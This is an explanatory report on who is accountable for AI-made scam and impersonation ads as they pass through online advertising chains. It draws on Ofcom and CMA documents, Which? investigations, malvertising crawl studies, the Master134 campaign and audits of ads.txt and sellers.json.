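# Accountability for AI-Made Scam Ads in the Online Advertising Chain

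## How an online ad reaches the reader, and who handles it

Fraudulent or scam advertising is paid advertising that defrauds the people who see it. Many scam ads are also impersonation ads, which falsely appear to come from, or be endorsed by, a real person or organisation. Generative AI has made impersonation cheap. One safety technology firm estimated that the price of cloning a voice fell from over $10,000 to a few dollars within a year, according to *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 1* (2026), in which Ofcom, the British communications regulator, explains its draft rules for large online services. Ofcom estimates that between 181,000 and 202,000 people in the UK lose money to a fraudulent ad every year. The true figure may be much higher, because Ofcom chose cautious assumptions and victims report only a minority of frauds.

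Scammers pay to place these ads. Intermediary companies sell the ad space, run the auctions and deliver the ads, and most of them earn money from each ad. These companies differ in what they know and what they can stop, which makes it hard to say who should be held accountable for the scams.

In 2025 the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the self-regulatory body of British advertising, received 2,589 reports of possible scam ads and sent 169 alerts to platforms. Ten alerts concerned deepfake videos, AI-made footage that imitates real people, and all ten ads promoted cryptocurrency scams. The ASA's *A year in scams* gives the example of a video that uses the likeness of the broadcaster David Attenborough. Before a video like that reached a phone, someone uploaded it, someone sold it an ad slot, and someone's servers delivered it. Who could have stopped it depends on the route it took.

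### Through an open-display chain

Suppose the scammers want to run the Attenborough video as an ad on a news site. News sites typically sell much of their ad space through an open-display chain, in which separate companies handle the buying, auction, selling and delivery.

Like any advertiser, scammers need a creative (the text, image, audio or video of an ad) and a landing page (the web page that opens when someone clicks the ad). They may hire a media agency to plan and run the campaign, or do it themselves. An advertiser ad server stores the creative and sends it out when an ad slot comes up. The advertiser or agency buys slots through a demand-side platform (DSP), software that bids for them on the advertiser's behalf.

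Publishers, the businesses whose sites and apps show the ads, use their own software. A supply-side platform (SSP) offers the publisher's slots for sale and collects bids, and a publisher ad server makes the final choice of ad. The exchange is the marketplace that matches advertisers' bids with publishers' slots. Exchanges used to be separate businesses, but most had merged with SSPs by 2020, as Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in *Appendix M* (2020) of its study of digital advertising. All these go-betweens are called advertising intermediaries.

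The auction starts when a reader opens an article. The page sends requests to several SSPs. Each SSP offers the slot to several DSPs, often with details about the reader. Each DSP compares the slot with all its customers' campaigns and calculates a bid. The SSPs rank the bids by price, adjust for any priorities the publisher has set, and send their winners to the publisher ad server. The server compares these with ads the publisher has sold directly and picks one to display.

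All of this happens while the page loads. Prebid, an open-source auction software project, gives a sample request in */openrtb2/auction* that allows bidders 500 milliseconds to reply. The sample reply contains a price, code that displays the ad, a link to an image, and the advertiser's web domain as the bidder states it. Nobody checks in that half-second whether an ad showing David Attenborough is genuine. A careful review has to happen earlier, while the ad is in storage, and Ofcom notes that there is often such a gap between when an ad is made and when it first appears. Some security firms, such as Confiant, also sell tools that scan ads and block bad ones in real time.

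Price mostly determines which ad wins the slot. Real-time auctions typically began as second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. In theory, bidders in these auctions should bid exactly what the slot is worth to them. The exchange Equativ now runs first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, according to its *Open RTB API integration*. Neither format penalises scammers, and one who expects to take thousands of pounds from a single victim can afford to outbid an honest shop for the same reader.

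The publisher is badly placed to help. Each page view sets off its own auction, and the bids depend partly on who is looking, so an editor who opens the same article may well see a different ad. The trade body IAB UK (2020) pointed out to the CMA that buyer and seller have no direct relationship in an open auction. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Volume 2* (2026) gives two examples of the problems this causes. In one, a user reports a suspicious ad, but the service that hosted the slot may be unable to see the ad it has to assess. In the other, the service wants to check that an advertiser really works for the organisation in the ad, but cannot tell who the advertiser is because it registered with an agency or a DSP at the other end of the chain.

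Publishers can still choose which intermediaries to deal with and give them lists of advertisers and types of ad to refuse. Prebid's *ortb2 blocking* describes software that compares the domain stated in each bid with the publisher's list of forbidden domains. Another setting rejects bids that state no domain. The comparison catches a bad domain only if the bidder states it truthfully and someone has already spotted it, so a domain that a scammer registered last week won't yet be on the list.

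In the early days of online advertising, publishers sold most of their space directly to advertisers and agencies, and knew who they were dealing with. Some space always went unsold because publishers couldn't predict exactly how many people would visit a page. Ad networks bought that space and resold it. Publishers offered this space to the networks one at a time, in order of the price each had agreed, which was slow and often missed the best offer. Real-time bidding let advertisers pay according to who was viewing the page, and from 2015 a technique called header bidding let publishers seek bids from all their SSPs at once. By 2018, according to figures the CMA quotes, more than 65 per cent of the top 1,000 British sites had adopted header bidding. Each step raised the price of a slot or filled it faster, but also gave publishers more channels through which ads from unknown advertisers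 could arrive, without giving them a way to identify those advertisers.

One company sometimes owns several links in the chain. When the CMA set out provisional findings against Google, the company had two buying tools, an exchange and a publisher ad server, and took about 20 per cent of the bid at the exchange alone, according to SCL's *CMA objects to Google's ad tech practices*. A company that owns so many links can in principle follow an ad from the buyer's account to the reader's screen. The claim that nobody in the open chain can see all of it is therefore weaker for ads that pass through one company's tools at every step.

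### What the companies said about one scam ad

The consumer association Which? followed a real ad of this kind for the February 2026 issue of its magazine. *How scammers use ads to target you on trusted websites* describes a vaguely titled ad on Yahoo's website that led to a fake BBC page. The page carried a made-up story in which the Bank of England was suing Martin Lewis, a well-known money-saving expert, over his remarks about a crypto-trading platform. The page then led to the platform, which asked for personal details.

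Taboola, a company that matches advertisers with news publishers, had placed the ad, though Which? reported that it did so unknowingly. Yahoo, whose page carried the ad, told Which? that it leaves checks on advertisers to Taboola, though it also works with firms that detect and block malicious ads in real time. Taboola said that it had investigated and removed the ad, and that its policy forbids fraudulent content. Even though this chain had only one main intermediary, rather than the four or five in the full version, Yahoo had not checked who was behind the ad.

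Which? does not say that AI made the Martin Lewis material, but Taboola also delivered a scam that was made with AI. An ad in the Google News app for a "ritual" against high blood sugar opened a site with a deepfake of Richard Branson and the television doctor Hilary Jones in a bogus ITV interview. Because the deepfake was on the landing page, a reviewer who looked only at the ad itself would have seen an odd health claim but no impersonation. Scammers can also hide the landing page by cloaking, which means showing reviewers something harmless while the intended victims see the scam.

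Scam ads can severely harm the people who click on them. Which?'s *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* quotes a man who saw what he thought was a BBC article on Yahoo, promoting a firm that called itself RoxoFX. A friendly caller encouraged him to start small, then to put in much more and take out loans, but the calls stopped once he had paid.

### Through a platform's own chain

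To run the Attenborough video on a large social network, the scammers open an advertising account with the platform, upload the video, choose an audience and set a budget. The platform's software reviews the ad, runs the auction and shows the winning ad in the platform's own app. This is an owned-and-operated chain, meaning that the platform that shows the ad runs every step. People in the trade call it a walled garden. Search engines work similarly, except that advertisers bid on the words people search for and usually pay only when somebody clicks.

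Most of the excuses available in the open chain don't apply here. According to Ofcom, the provider knows which account holders want to advertise, so it can verify them, and it can see each ad before it goes live. When it receives a complaint, it can connect the ad to an account and act against both.

A platform can know which account placed an ad, however, without knowing who controls the account. In *How Meta's social networks became a platform for investment scams*, the security company Kaspersky reports that an Instagram ad with a deepfake of the investment strategist Brian Belski ran in the name of a Facebook page that had existed since October 2023, at first under an unrelated name. Its researchers think the scammers had probably bought the page ready-made or stolen it, and had let it age so that it would look less suspicious. A platform may know even less about an advertiser when it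 sells through resellers, which are agencies that pass on access to the platform's advertising accounts.

The two routes look much the same to the victim. Which?'s *We exposed a global AI scam* describes a man called Balaram, who saw a social media ad for Quantum AI and entered his details on the site it linked to. A "financial adviser" contacted him on WhatsApp and persuaded him to invest $250, which seemed to double in two days.

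Most of the largest services use chains of their own. Ofcom asked many of the most widely used social networks and search engines in Britain how they place ads, and the large majority had some form of owned-and-operated chain. Some used outside intermediaries as well, generally for part of their advertising, so that two ads on the same service may have come by different routes. Ofcom calls this an initial analysis, and it rests on what the companies themselves reported. It does weaken one common defence, though. The complexity of the open chain is a fair explanation for a newspaper, and much less of one for a social network that sells, checks and delivers its own ads. (Where a service really does lack control, Ofcom proposes that it should get its intermediaries to do the checking.)

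The table shows each party's usual position, but contracts and technical arrangements vary. Anyone who has the ad's link can in principle open the landing page, though cloaking may show them a harmless version. The fees in the open chain are those listed in the CMA's *Appendix R: fees in the adtech stack*.

| Party | Knows the advertiser? | Sees the creative? | Sees the landing page? | Gets paid? | Can block the ad? |
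|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser (here the scammer) | Is the advertiser | Yes, supplies it | Yes, controls it | Pays for the slot; profits from victims | Can withdraw it |
| Media agency, if there is one | Yes, as a client | Yes | If it opens the link | Fee for planning and running the campaign | Yes, by refusing the client |
| Advertiser ad server | Knows its customer, who may be an agency | Yes, stores it | If it tests the link | Fee for delivery and monitoring | Yes, by not serving it |
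| DSP | Knows its customer, who may be an agency | Usually, if it reviews ads before bidding | If it tests the link | Fee for buying the slot | Yes, by closing the account or not bidding |
| Exchange and SSP | Often only the DSP and the stated domain | Can scan the code that comes with the bid | If it tests the link | Fee for the sale | Yes, by rejecting the bid |
| Publisher ad server | Rarely | Can scan the winning ad | If it tests the link | Fee for the final selection | Yes, under the publisher's rules |
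| Publisher | Often not, except in direct deals | Often not before it appears, sometimes not afterwards | If it finds the ad and clicks | What remains after the fees | Partly, through blocklists, scanning tools and choice of partners |
| Reader | No | Yes | Yes, the real one | No; bears the loss | No; can only report it |
| Platform with its own chain | Knows the account holder | Yes, before it goes live | If it tests the link | Keeps most or all of the price | Yes, at every stage |

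Almost every company in the table could block the ad if it knew the ad was a scam. The agency, the DSP and the platform that runs its own chain are closest to the advertiser, so they are best able to find out who is paying. Only the reader, who knows least about the advertiser, is sure to see the real landing page.

### Three kinds of abuse

People in the advertising business often confuse fraudulent advertising with ad fraud, and Ofcom has spelled out the difference. Ad fraud means faking views, clicks or websites so that advertisers pay for nothing. For example, someone might run a program that clicks on a shoe company's ads all night, and the shoe company loses money. In fraudulent advertising, a real person sees a real ad and loses money to the scam behind it.

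Malvertising is the use of ads to deliver malware or to send people to harmful pages. Which? found a case on the Daily Mail's website, where the ad company Outbrain had placed an ad for an eye test. Clicking the ad led to a page that asked permission to send notifications, and agreeing set off a stream of fake virus warnings in the names of McAfee and Norton. The investigators had to wipe the device. In such a case, the device's owner may lose data or time before any money changes hands. Malvertising and scam ads can overlap, since a harmful page may also try to sell something fraudulent, but they call for different checks. A scanner that looks for hostile code can miss a crypto scam, which may need only a believable video and a form to fill in.

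### Why ad fraud gets more attention

An advertiser that pays for fake clicks can dispute the bill, move its budget or buy tools that detect bots. The victim of a scam ad has bought nothing from the platform or the exchange, so they have no bill to dispute or budget to move. Ofcom gives the example of chargebacks, the fees that a payment processor charges a merchant when shoppers dispute a purchase. These fees give merchants a reason to behave, but a company that sells advertising faces them only when an advertiser disputes the cost of its ads, not when an ad defrauds someone.

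Removing scam ads also costs providers money, because they sell fewer ads and their checks slow down honest customers as well as dishonest ones. Ofcom concludes that providers have weak incentives to act, though it recognises that a service full of scams loses the trust of users and advertisers. How much that loss of trust affects a provider depends on whether users and advertisers can leave, and in 2020 the CMA found that Google and Meta accounted for most of the search and display advertising market in Britain.

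Research suggests that advertisers, the customers with the power to complain, put little pressure on platforms over scam ads. For Ofcom's *Online Advertising Pathways* (2026), Jigsaw Research gave an online task to 40 people who buy or manage advertising, then interviewed 25 of them, between November 2025 and January 2026. They worried most about hitting their campaign targets. Ad fraud came readily to mind, especially among specialists, because it spoiled their results, and some paid for outside products to filter out bots. Scam ads had become "somewhat normalised", and protection against them was not a conscious factor in choosing a platform. A few avoided X because its ads felt like scams to them, and an advertiser at a large company who had seen a fake Martin Lewis ad on Facebook feared that customers would become suspicious of genuine financial ads. But most felt that they could not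 realistically do without Google and Meta. A sample of 40 cannot show how common these views are.

Ad fraud also remains unsolved, despite a stronger motive to stop it. The same advertisers said the two dominant platforms gave them too little data to tell real clicks from fake ones. If paying customers struggle to get ad fraud dealt with, readers, who pay the platforms nothing, can expect to find it harder to get scam ads dealt with.

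### What accountability means

In this report, a company is accountable for a scam ad if it must explain its part in the ad and put right what it could have prevented. How much it owes depends on the answers to four questions. Who had control, meaning the ability to refuse the advertiser or stop the ad? Who knew what the ad was, or could have found out with a reasonable check? Whom can investigators trace afterwards? Who pays for the checks, and for the loss when the checks fail?

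The Martin Lewis ad shows how the ability to stop a scam, knowledge of it and the resulting loss can fall to different parties. Taboola could have refused the advertiser, and Yahoo could have blocked the ad or chosen different partners. According to Which?, Taboola did not know what it was placing, but either company could have followed the link, as Which? did. Taboola had dealt with whoever bought the slot, so anyone trying to trace the buyer would have to start there, and might find only a false name. Anyone who invested would have borne the loss, at least at first.

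A company is legally liable only when a court or regulator, applying a rule in force, can make it pay or change what it does. A demand-side platform that could have turned a scammer away may still face no penalty, because no law where it operates required it to check advertisers. A bank may have to refund the victim even though nobody at the bank saw the ad.

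## Web crawls that traced malicious ads to their sources

Researchers can follow an ad through part of the open-display chain without any company's records. They use a crawler, a program that opens a long list of pages in a web browser and records everything that loads. From 2008 onwards, several teams used crawlers to study malvertising, and their findings explain how bad ads get past companies that check carefully. The findings are less useful for understanding a deepfake that promotes a fake investment, because most of the tests looked for harmful code.

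### How a crawl works

For *Knowing Your Enemy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012) crawled the home pages of 90,000 leading websites between June and September 2011. Their crawler visited each page every three days and loaded it three times per visit, since each load can show different ads. It ran on 12 virtual machines with separate internet addresses, identified itself as Internet Explorer 6, and deleted its cookies after every page.

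The researchers then worked out which request had led to which. A browser's request for a file often includes the address of the page that prompted it, and a server that redirects the browser sends back the next address. Scripts can redirect a browser without leaving either record, so the team also searched the scripts for addresses that the browser contacted next. The linked requests form a redirect chain from the publisher's page, through one or more ad networks, to the server that delivers the ad. The team identified the ad companies by comparing the addresses with EasyList, a list that ad-blocking software uses. They then checked every address in the ad chains with two malware scanners, Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft Forefront.

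A chain like this shows which companies passed the ad along and which domain delivered it, but not who the advertiser was, because no record of the payment passes through the browser.

Crawlers also miss a lot of ads. A browser without cookies has no history, so it is unlikely to receive ads aimed at people who have been reading about pensions. Li's crawler did not click on anything, so it missed any harmful page that opens only after a click. Ads inside apps need separate tools. *When Ad Networks Misbehave* (2026) describes one built to study Android apps in China, and reports that a type of abusive ad activated more often in second-tier cities than in the largest ones. A crawler in one data centre would miss that difference. *Ads for Agents* (2026) points to a newer gap, since AI agents can now receive ads as text and follow the links without opening a browser.

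Attackers also use cloaking against crawlers. In one campaign that Li and colleagues traced, a fake virus scanner reached visitors through 65 publishers' pages. The attackers' server redirected each internet address at most once, and only if the visitor seemed to be using Internet Explorer. Another server in the chain sent nothing malicious to addresses in Amazon's data centres, where researchers might well run a crawler.

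### The early crawls

The first large studies focused on drive-by downloads, in which malware installs itself through a security hole as soon as a page opens. *Drive-by Downloads via Ads* (Provos and colleagues, 2008) started from known malicious pages and traced the chains behind them. On average, ads delivered the malware on only 2 per cent of the sites that led visitors to it. But ads run on popular sites, so those sites made up 12 per cent of the Google search results that led to malware.

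Provos and colleagues counted 55 ad networks in the chains where companies had resold the ad slot. Five networks appeared in about 75 per cent of the chains that delivered malware through ads. Half of the chains took more than six redirects to reach the malware. In one case, a Dutch radio station's website showed a banner from a German ad company, which redirected the browser to an American company. The browser then went through two more advertisers in the Netherlands to an exploit site in Austria, which installed several malicious programs. The researchers thought it unlikely that the first companies in the chain knew about the malware.

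Li and colleagues also found that malicious chains averaged 8.11 addresses, compared with 3.59 for ad chains in general. The malicious domains were typically new, stayed in use for about three days on average, and tended to appear next to each other in the chain. The researchers used these patterns to build a detector called MadTracer, which examines three neighbouring addresses at a time and ignores the ad's content. It caught 15 times as many malicious chains as the two scanners combined, and about 5 per cent of its detections were wrong. More than 1 per cent of the home pages with display ads had led to malvertising at some point in the crawl.

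Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues (2014), in *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue*, collected 673,596 ads over three months. They ran each ad's code in an emulated browser, checked its domains against 49 blacklists, and submitted any download to 51 antivirus products. About 1 per cent of the ads failed at least one test. An ordinary web user probably faced a lower risk, since the crawl included sites that an antivirus company had previously flagged. Nearly three-quarters of the detections came from blacklists, so they depended on someone having already reported the domain.

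At a few ad networks, more than a third of the ads were malicious, while the tests found none at others. Larger networks generally did better, though one that delivered almost 3 per cent of all the ads was responsible for many of the malicious ones. Readers couldn't protect themselves by sticking to well-known sites, because the 10,000 most popular sites carried 77 per cent of all the ads and 82 per cent of the malicious ones.

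These percentages come from a web of Flash and Internet Explorer 6, so they don't measure how common malicious ads are now. The studies are still useful because they show what happens when companies resell ad slots.

### How a careful exchange delivers a careless one's ad

An exchange that wins a slot can pass it to another company instead of filling it with one of its own customers' ads. It sends the reader's browser code that requests an ad from a second company, which can pass the request to a third. The browser then collects the ad directly from the last company's server, so the first exchange may never see the ad, even if it scans everything its own customers upload.

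The fake virus scanner got through this way. The attackers set up their own ad network, adsloader.com, with a name resembling a legitimate company's, and arranged for Google's DoubleClick exchange to pass ad slots to it. Li and colleagues found 101 malicious chains that included DoubleClick. DoubleClick connected directly to a malicious address in only eight of them, and the others involved further ad networks. The campaign used more than 24 ad networks, and Google Safe Browsing blocked none of them.

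Zarras and colleagues saw companies resell an ad slot up to 15 times before it showed a harmless ad, and up to 30 times before it showed a malicious one. Only 2 per cent of the malicious ads had gone through more than 15 auctions. Towards the end of these long chains, the only companies still trading were usually networks the researchers had already caught delivering malicious ads. The researchers suggest that less reputable exchanges get a slot after the larger ones have failed to fill it.

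A publisher that deals only with a reputable exchange can therefore still show ads from companies it has never heard of. To combat ad fraud, the industry later introduced public files that list who may sell a publisher's ad slots, but a listing doesn't mean that anyone has checked the seller's ads. The exchange has more control than the publisher because it chooses which companies to resell to. It can fairly claim that it never saw a particular ad, but that excuse gets weaker each time the same partner delivers another bad one.

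### Master134

A 2018 campaign shows how hard it is to establish what the companies in such a chain knew. According to Check Point Research's *A Malvertising Campaign of Secrets and Lies* (2018), an attacker the researchers nicknamed Master134 broke into more than 10,000 WordPress sites and redirected their visitors to a single server.

Master134 posed as an ordinary publisher and sold the hijacked visitors to Adsterra, an ad network. Adsterra sold them to three resellers, ExoClick, EvoLeads and AdventureFeeds, which sold them to their own customers. The final buyers were criminals, many of whom ran exploit kits, ready-made tools that look for security holes in a visitor's browser and install malware through them.

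Check Point found it suspicious that this traffic always reached criminals. It argued that the scheme could work only if the ad network overlooked it, either deliberately or because it lacked the technology to check advertisers. It also speculated that the criminals paid Master134 directly to send them the traffic. SecurityWeek's coverage of the original report listed a fourth reseller, AdKernel. Two days after publishing the report, Check Point announced that a reseller it had named was not involved, and AdKernel no longer appears in the report.

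In *Inside 'Master134'*, SearchSecurity later connected eight ad firms to the campaign: Adsterra, AdKernel, AdventureFeeds, EvoLeads, ExoClick, ExplorAds, Propeller Ads and Yeesshh. All denied wrongdoing. Many insisted that they had known nothing about the campaign and had suspended the accounts responsible as soon as they heard of it. None would name the customers behind those accounts, citing privacy policies and government regulations.

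An anonymous executive at a security company told SearchSecurity that the firms were probably telling the truth, but had arranged their businesses so that they wouldn't find out: "They don't necessarily know, and they don't want to know." Lotem Finkelsteen of Check Point argued that the firms had either ignored obvious signs or welcomed the revenue. Both critics worked for companies that sell security products, and neither offered direct evidence of what anyone at the ad firms knew.

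When SearchSecurity looked up two domains that had been central to the campaign, all 67 of VirusTotal's scanning engines rated them clean, so a standard scan wouldn't have been enough. Check Point found the hacked sites by tracing where the traffic came from. An ad network could trace a publisher's traffic the same way before paying it.

Exposure had a limited effect. Finkelsteen saw less hijacked traffic reach the exploit kits through the resellers, but he couldn't tell whether the resellers had withdrawn or Master134 had dropped them. More than six months later, he had seen no sign that Adsterra had changed its behaviour. Master134 moved traffic through other networks.

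### The fixes, and the turn to persuasion

Most ads load in an iframe, which is a small page inside the main page. Browsers stop code in the iframe from reading the rest of the page, but in 2014 that code could still redirect the whole page to another address. Publishers could prevent this by marking the iframe as "sandboxed", but Zarras and colleagues found that none of the sites they crawled did so.

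Sandboxed frames have since become common. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a study of AI training data, describes them as a structural feature of online advertising. In 2018, Google Chrome began to block redirects from other companies' frames unless the user had interacted with the frame. The main browsers had dropped Java plug-ins by then, and they dropped Flash around the end of 2020, which removed two frequent targets of exploit kits.

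Scanning seems to have improved too, although the evidence comes from a company that sells scanning. Confiant's *Demand Quality Report for Q3 2019* (2019) compared 13 selling platforms and found fewer malicious ads at nearly all of them than in the previous quarter. Google's exchange was consistently among the best. A change over one quarter isn't enough to tell whether scanning caused the improvement.

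*Towards Measuring and Mitigating Social Engineering Software Download Attacks* (2016) gives the clearest sign that attackers were turning to persuasion. Nelms, Perdisci and colleagues monitored a university network with tens of thousands of users for two months, recording downloads of Windows programs and tracing each one back through the pages that had led to it. They found 2,004 downloads in which someone had tricked the user into installing malicious or unwanted software, and only 26 drive-by downloads. More than 80 per cent of the tricks started with an ad, typically from a small number of poorly policed ad networks.

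Many of these ads impersonated a brand. They told people that Flash or Java was out of date, or that they needed a new video player to watch a film. In nearly half the cases, the user got a free program they might have wanted, bundled with unwanted software.

Nelms and colleagues studied only one network and had no earlier count to compare with. They also counted only successful attacks, so the small number of drive-by downloads partly reflects how well browsers were already blocking them. Exploit kits were still in use two years later, in the Master134 campaign. Still, the ratio of 77 to one suggests that by 2016 it was much easier to trick users than to exploit their browsers.

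Malware still reaches people through ads, but attackers now often get the victim to install it. Infostealers' *DeceptionAds* describes a campaign of the same name, in which ads led people to a fake captcha whose instructions tricked them into running a malicious command on their own computers. Check Point Research's *Sealed Chain of Deception* (2025) reports that attackers placed around 35,000 ads in the first half of 2025 for fake versions of almost 50 cryptocurrency apps. A browser can't easily protect people who believe they are installing the real app.

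Other scammers use no malware. An ad-security company wrote on the website of Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, that fake celebrity endorsements had surged during the Covid pandemic. Scammers could afford the slots because ad prices had fallen, and the ads evaded security tools because people clicked on them willingly. The company urged publishers to inspect the landing page as well as the ad.

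In 2019 Phani Vadrevu and Roberto Perdisci published a study of how to discover and track campaigns that manipulate people. *SENet* (2024) started from websites that use mostly low-tier ad networks and collected images of the pages they led to, in order to train software to recognise manipulative pages by their appearance. *PP3D* (2025) puts a visual detector of this kind inside the browser. These tools examine what the victim sees, which matters more than the page's code when the message itself is fraudulent.

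### What the newest crawls found

In the largest recent crawl, *Paid to Look Like Truth*, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) looked for ads that lead to fake articles. They visited 450 news sites between October 2024 and February 2025, from two locations in the EU and one in the United States. They collected 186,124 ad addresses and, unlike Li's team, opened the landing pages.

The researchers looked for "problematic advertorials", pages on suspicious domains that imitate journalism to sell a product. Their system flagged a page if it had structural features of an advertorial, such as a customer comments section or certain legal disclaimers, and if a classifier that drew on 19 security and analytics services classified its domain as risky. When the researchers checked 731 landing pages by hand, every page the system had flagged was an advertorial, but the system had missed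 about 40 per cent of the advertorials.

Depending on the location, between 35 and 37 per cent of the news sites, including The Guardian, Euronews and CNN, served at least one ad for such a page. Many of the pages sold health products, and some used fake comments or invented authors. One "author" appeared with the same name and photo on at least 11 domains. Some domains showed the advertorial only to people who arrived through the full link, while anyone who typed in only the domain name saw a page for an architecture firm or a blank page.

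Taboola delivered about 64 per cent of the ads for these pages, and Outbrain about 31 per cent. Which? found individual scams that both companies had placed, and the crawl suggests that those cases were part of a wider pattern. The figures don't show that either company is more careless than its rivals, because the researchers didn't compare them with the total number of ads each company delivered. Problematic advertorials also include some that aren't frauds, such as those that sell a real pillow with exaggerated claims.

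The typical advertorial was less than half the size of an ordinary ad's landing page and contacted fewer outside companies, so someone looking for suspicious code would have had less to examine.

For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads*, Dekker (2025) searched Google for 605 brands together with words such as "login" and "support". He classed 7.9 per cent of the 52,000 ads he collected over 24 days as abusive. Most of these were bought by marketers who used a brand's name to send people to its real website through links that earned the marketers a commission, which harmed the brand more than the user. The rest, about 0.7 per cent of all the ads, included phishing pages and fake technical support. VirusTotal flagged the landing domain as malicious for only 84 ads.

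One of the fake support ads led to Facebook's real website. The scammers had built a link that opened Facebook's search page with their phone number in the search box, so the number appeared under Facebook's name. Google requires the address shown in an ad to match the domain it leads to, and this ad met that rule. The domain was old and reputable, and the page contained no malware and nothing false except the claim that the number belonged to Facebook.

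Google also shows users the advertiser's name, which crawls of the open chain can't provide. But the named advertiser may be an accomplice or another victim. Dekker found people renting out or reselling accounts whose owners had passed Google's identity checks. Criminals also steal accounts, often through fake ads for Google Ads itself, according to Malwarebytes' *The great Google Ads heist* (2025).

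### What still works when the code is harmless

Sandboxed frames and redirect blocking do not stop a deepfake of David Attenborough, because the video stays in its frame and the reader chooses to click. A malware scanner would not flag it either.

Scanners can still catch some of these ads by examining the landing page and its domain. Nelms and colleagues built a detector that relied on signs such as the age and popularity of the domains. In a later test, it caught 91 per cent of the ad-driven tricks and wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of harmless downloads. It caught only 65 per cent of free programs bundled with unwanted software, which often came from established domains. Scammers could weaken this kind of check by buying old domains, and it could also flag honest new shops.

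Most people have weaker tools. *ReDence* (2026) tested browser protections and commercial anti-scam tools on 4,042 scam websites. At least one tool detected 61 per cent of the sites that tried to steal passwords, but only 17 per cent of the others, which include fake investment sites that ask for a phone number and a deposit. The researchers had found the sites with their own detector, so the gap between the two groups is more informative than either percentage.

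The most transferable ideas from the early crawls concern the companies in the chain. Zarras and colleagues proposed that ad networks share a blacklist of rejected ads, so that a scammer turned away by one network couldn't go to the next. They also suggested temporarily barring a network from resale auctions if it delivers malicious ads. Both measures could apply to deepfakes as easily as to viruses, provided that someone identifies the deepfakes first. Because AI makes it easy to produce new versions of a video, the blacklist would need to cover accounts and landing pages as well as ads. The threat of suspension would give exchanges a reason to check their partners, but it has no equivalent on a social network that sells and shows its own ads.

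## Audits of the industry's remedies for ad fraud

Advertisers lose money when a seller lies about where their ads will appear. Since 2017 the industry has tried to prevent this with public files that let any buyer check any seller, and researchers have audited the files several times. Their findings are relevant to scam ads because the industry has also proposed similar files that would identify buyers.

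Domain spoofing prompted the first file, ads.txt. In domain spoofing, a seller offers ad slots that it falsely claims belong to a well-known publisher such as CNN. The advertiser pays CNN's price, but the ad appears on a worthless site or nowhere at all. An operation called Methbot impersonated more than 6,000 publishers and made $5 million a day, according to an estimate quoted in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (Bashir, Arshad and colleagues, 2019). Buyers couldn't easily detect the fraud because they had no way to find out which companies a publisher had authorised to sell its slots.

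### How a buyer checks a seller

A publisher can now list those companies in a text file called ads.txt on its own website. The file tells advertisers explicitly who may sell the publisher's slots, as IAB Tech Lab (2017), the trade body that wrote the standard, explained when it was new. Suppose a newspaper at dailynews.example publishes these three lines:

```
exchange.example, 1234, DIRECT
slotmart.example, 42, DIRECT
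exchange.example, 5678, RESELLER
```

The newspaper controls account 1234 at an exchange and account 42 at a reseller called Slotmart. The third line lets Slotmart offer the newspaper's slots through Slotmart's own account at the exchange, 5678.

The exchange publishes a second file, sellers.json, which lists everyone it pays. The file shows that account 1234 belongs to the newspaper, a publisher, and account 5678 to Slotmart, an intermediary. Slotmart's own sellers.json file shows that account 42 belongs to the newspaper.

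The third standard, the SupplyChain object, is a list of every company that has sold or resold the slot, sent with each request for bids. When a slot is offered through Slotmart and the exchange, the buyer looks up both companies' accounts in their sellers.json files, then checks that the newspaper's ads.txt file authorises both. Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object* describes much the same steps. Software can do these checks with stored copies of the files, so they needn't slow the auction.

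A fraudster opens account 9999 at the exchange and offers an ad slot that is supposedly on dailynews.example, but its viewers are bots. The buyer's software finds no line for account 9999 in the newspaper's file, so it doesn't bid. The fraudster can't add the line because only the newspaper can change the files on its website.

If the fraudster instead put the newspaper's account number in the request, the account would pass the check, but the exchange would pay the newspaper. To make money this way, the fraudster needs either a deal with the account's owner or an intermediary that runs both sites through one account, and both turned out to be possible.

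### How widely companies used ads.txt

Bashir and colleagues downloaded the ads.txt files of the 100,000 most popular websites 26 times between January 2018 and April 2019, adding newly popular sites as they went. They also crawled the sites to see which companies were selling and buying the ads. Among sites that sold ad space by real-time auction, the share with an ads.txt file rose from 47 to 62 per cent.

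Companies also got better at obeying the files. In April 2018 the researchers found no unauthorised sales at 46 per cent of the publishers that had a file. A year later, the figure was 77 per cent.

Google had given publishers a strong reason to adopt ads.txt by announcing that, by the end of 2018, buyers on its exchange would by default buy only slots that ads.txt could authenticate. A publisher without a file stood to lose bids. Spelling mistakes could also lose sales. The trade publication Digiday reported that buyers' filters were skipping publishers' slots because the publishers had misspelled sellers' names.

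The new rule still left gaps. Only 59 per cent of the publishers whose slots passed through Google's exchange had an ads.txt file, so the exchange still handled slots that nobody could check. More than half of the 2,381 seller domains in the files did not work, often because of a typing error such as "rubicnproject.com". Unauthorised sales also tended to happen further along the chain, where less reputable companies traded. Zarras and colleagues had seen the same pattern with malicious ads.

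Some files were so long that they can't have excluded many sellers. A third of publishers had at least 100 valid lines, and 1 per cent had at least 1,000. According to Digiday, resellers were asking publishers to list them even when they had no relationship with the publisher.

Bashir and colleagues couldn't tell whether ads.txt had reduced fraud. They tried to become a publisher to test it, but the exchanges they contacted wanted a site with millions of visitors a month. The analytics company Pixalate claimed a 10 per cent reduction in ad fraud. The audit does establish that companies will adopt a disclosure standard quickly when a large buyer stops paying those who don't.

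### Unrelated sites on one account

A company that owns several websites can sell all their ad slots through one account, which the industry calls pooling. Pooling is legitimate, so a buyer can't reject a slot just because the site and the account holder have different names. A pool is "dark" if the sites sharing the account have unrelated owners.

*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* (Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq, 2022) explains how a dark pool, in which several sites share one exchange account, defeats the ads.txt and sellers.json check. A respectable sports site passes an exchange's review and gets an account, then lets a fake sports site use it in return for a share of the revenue. The fake site lists the account in its own ads.txt file, the exchange's sellers.json file confirms that the account exists, and the buyer assumes that the exchange has reviewed the fake site.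 An intermediary can also put both sites on one account without telling either.

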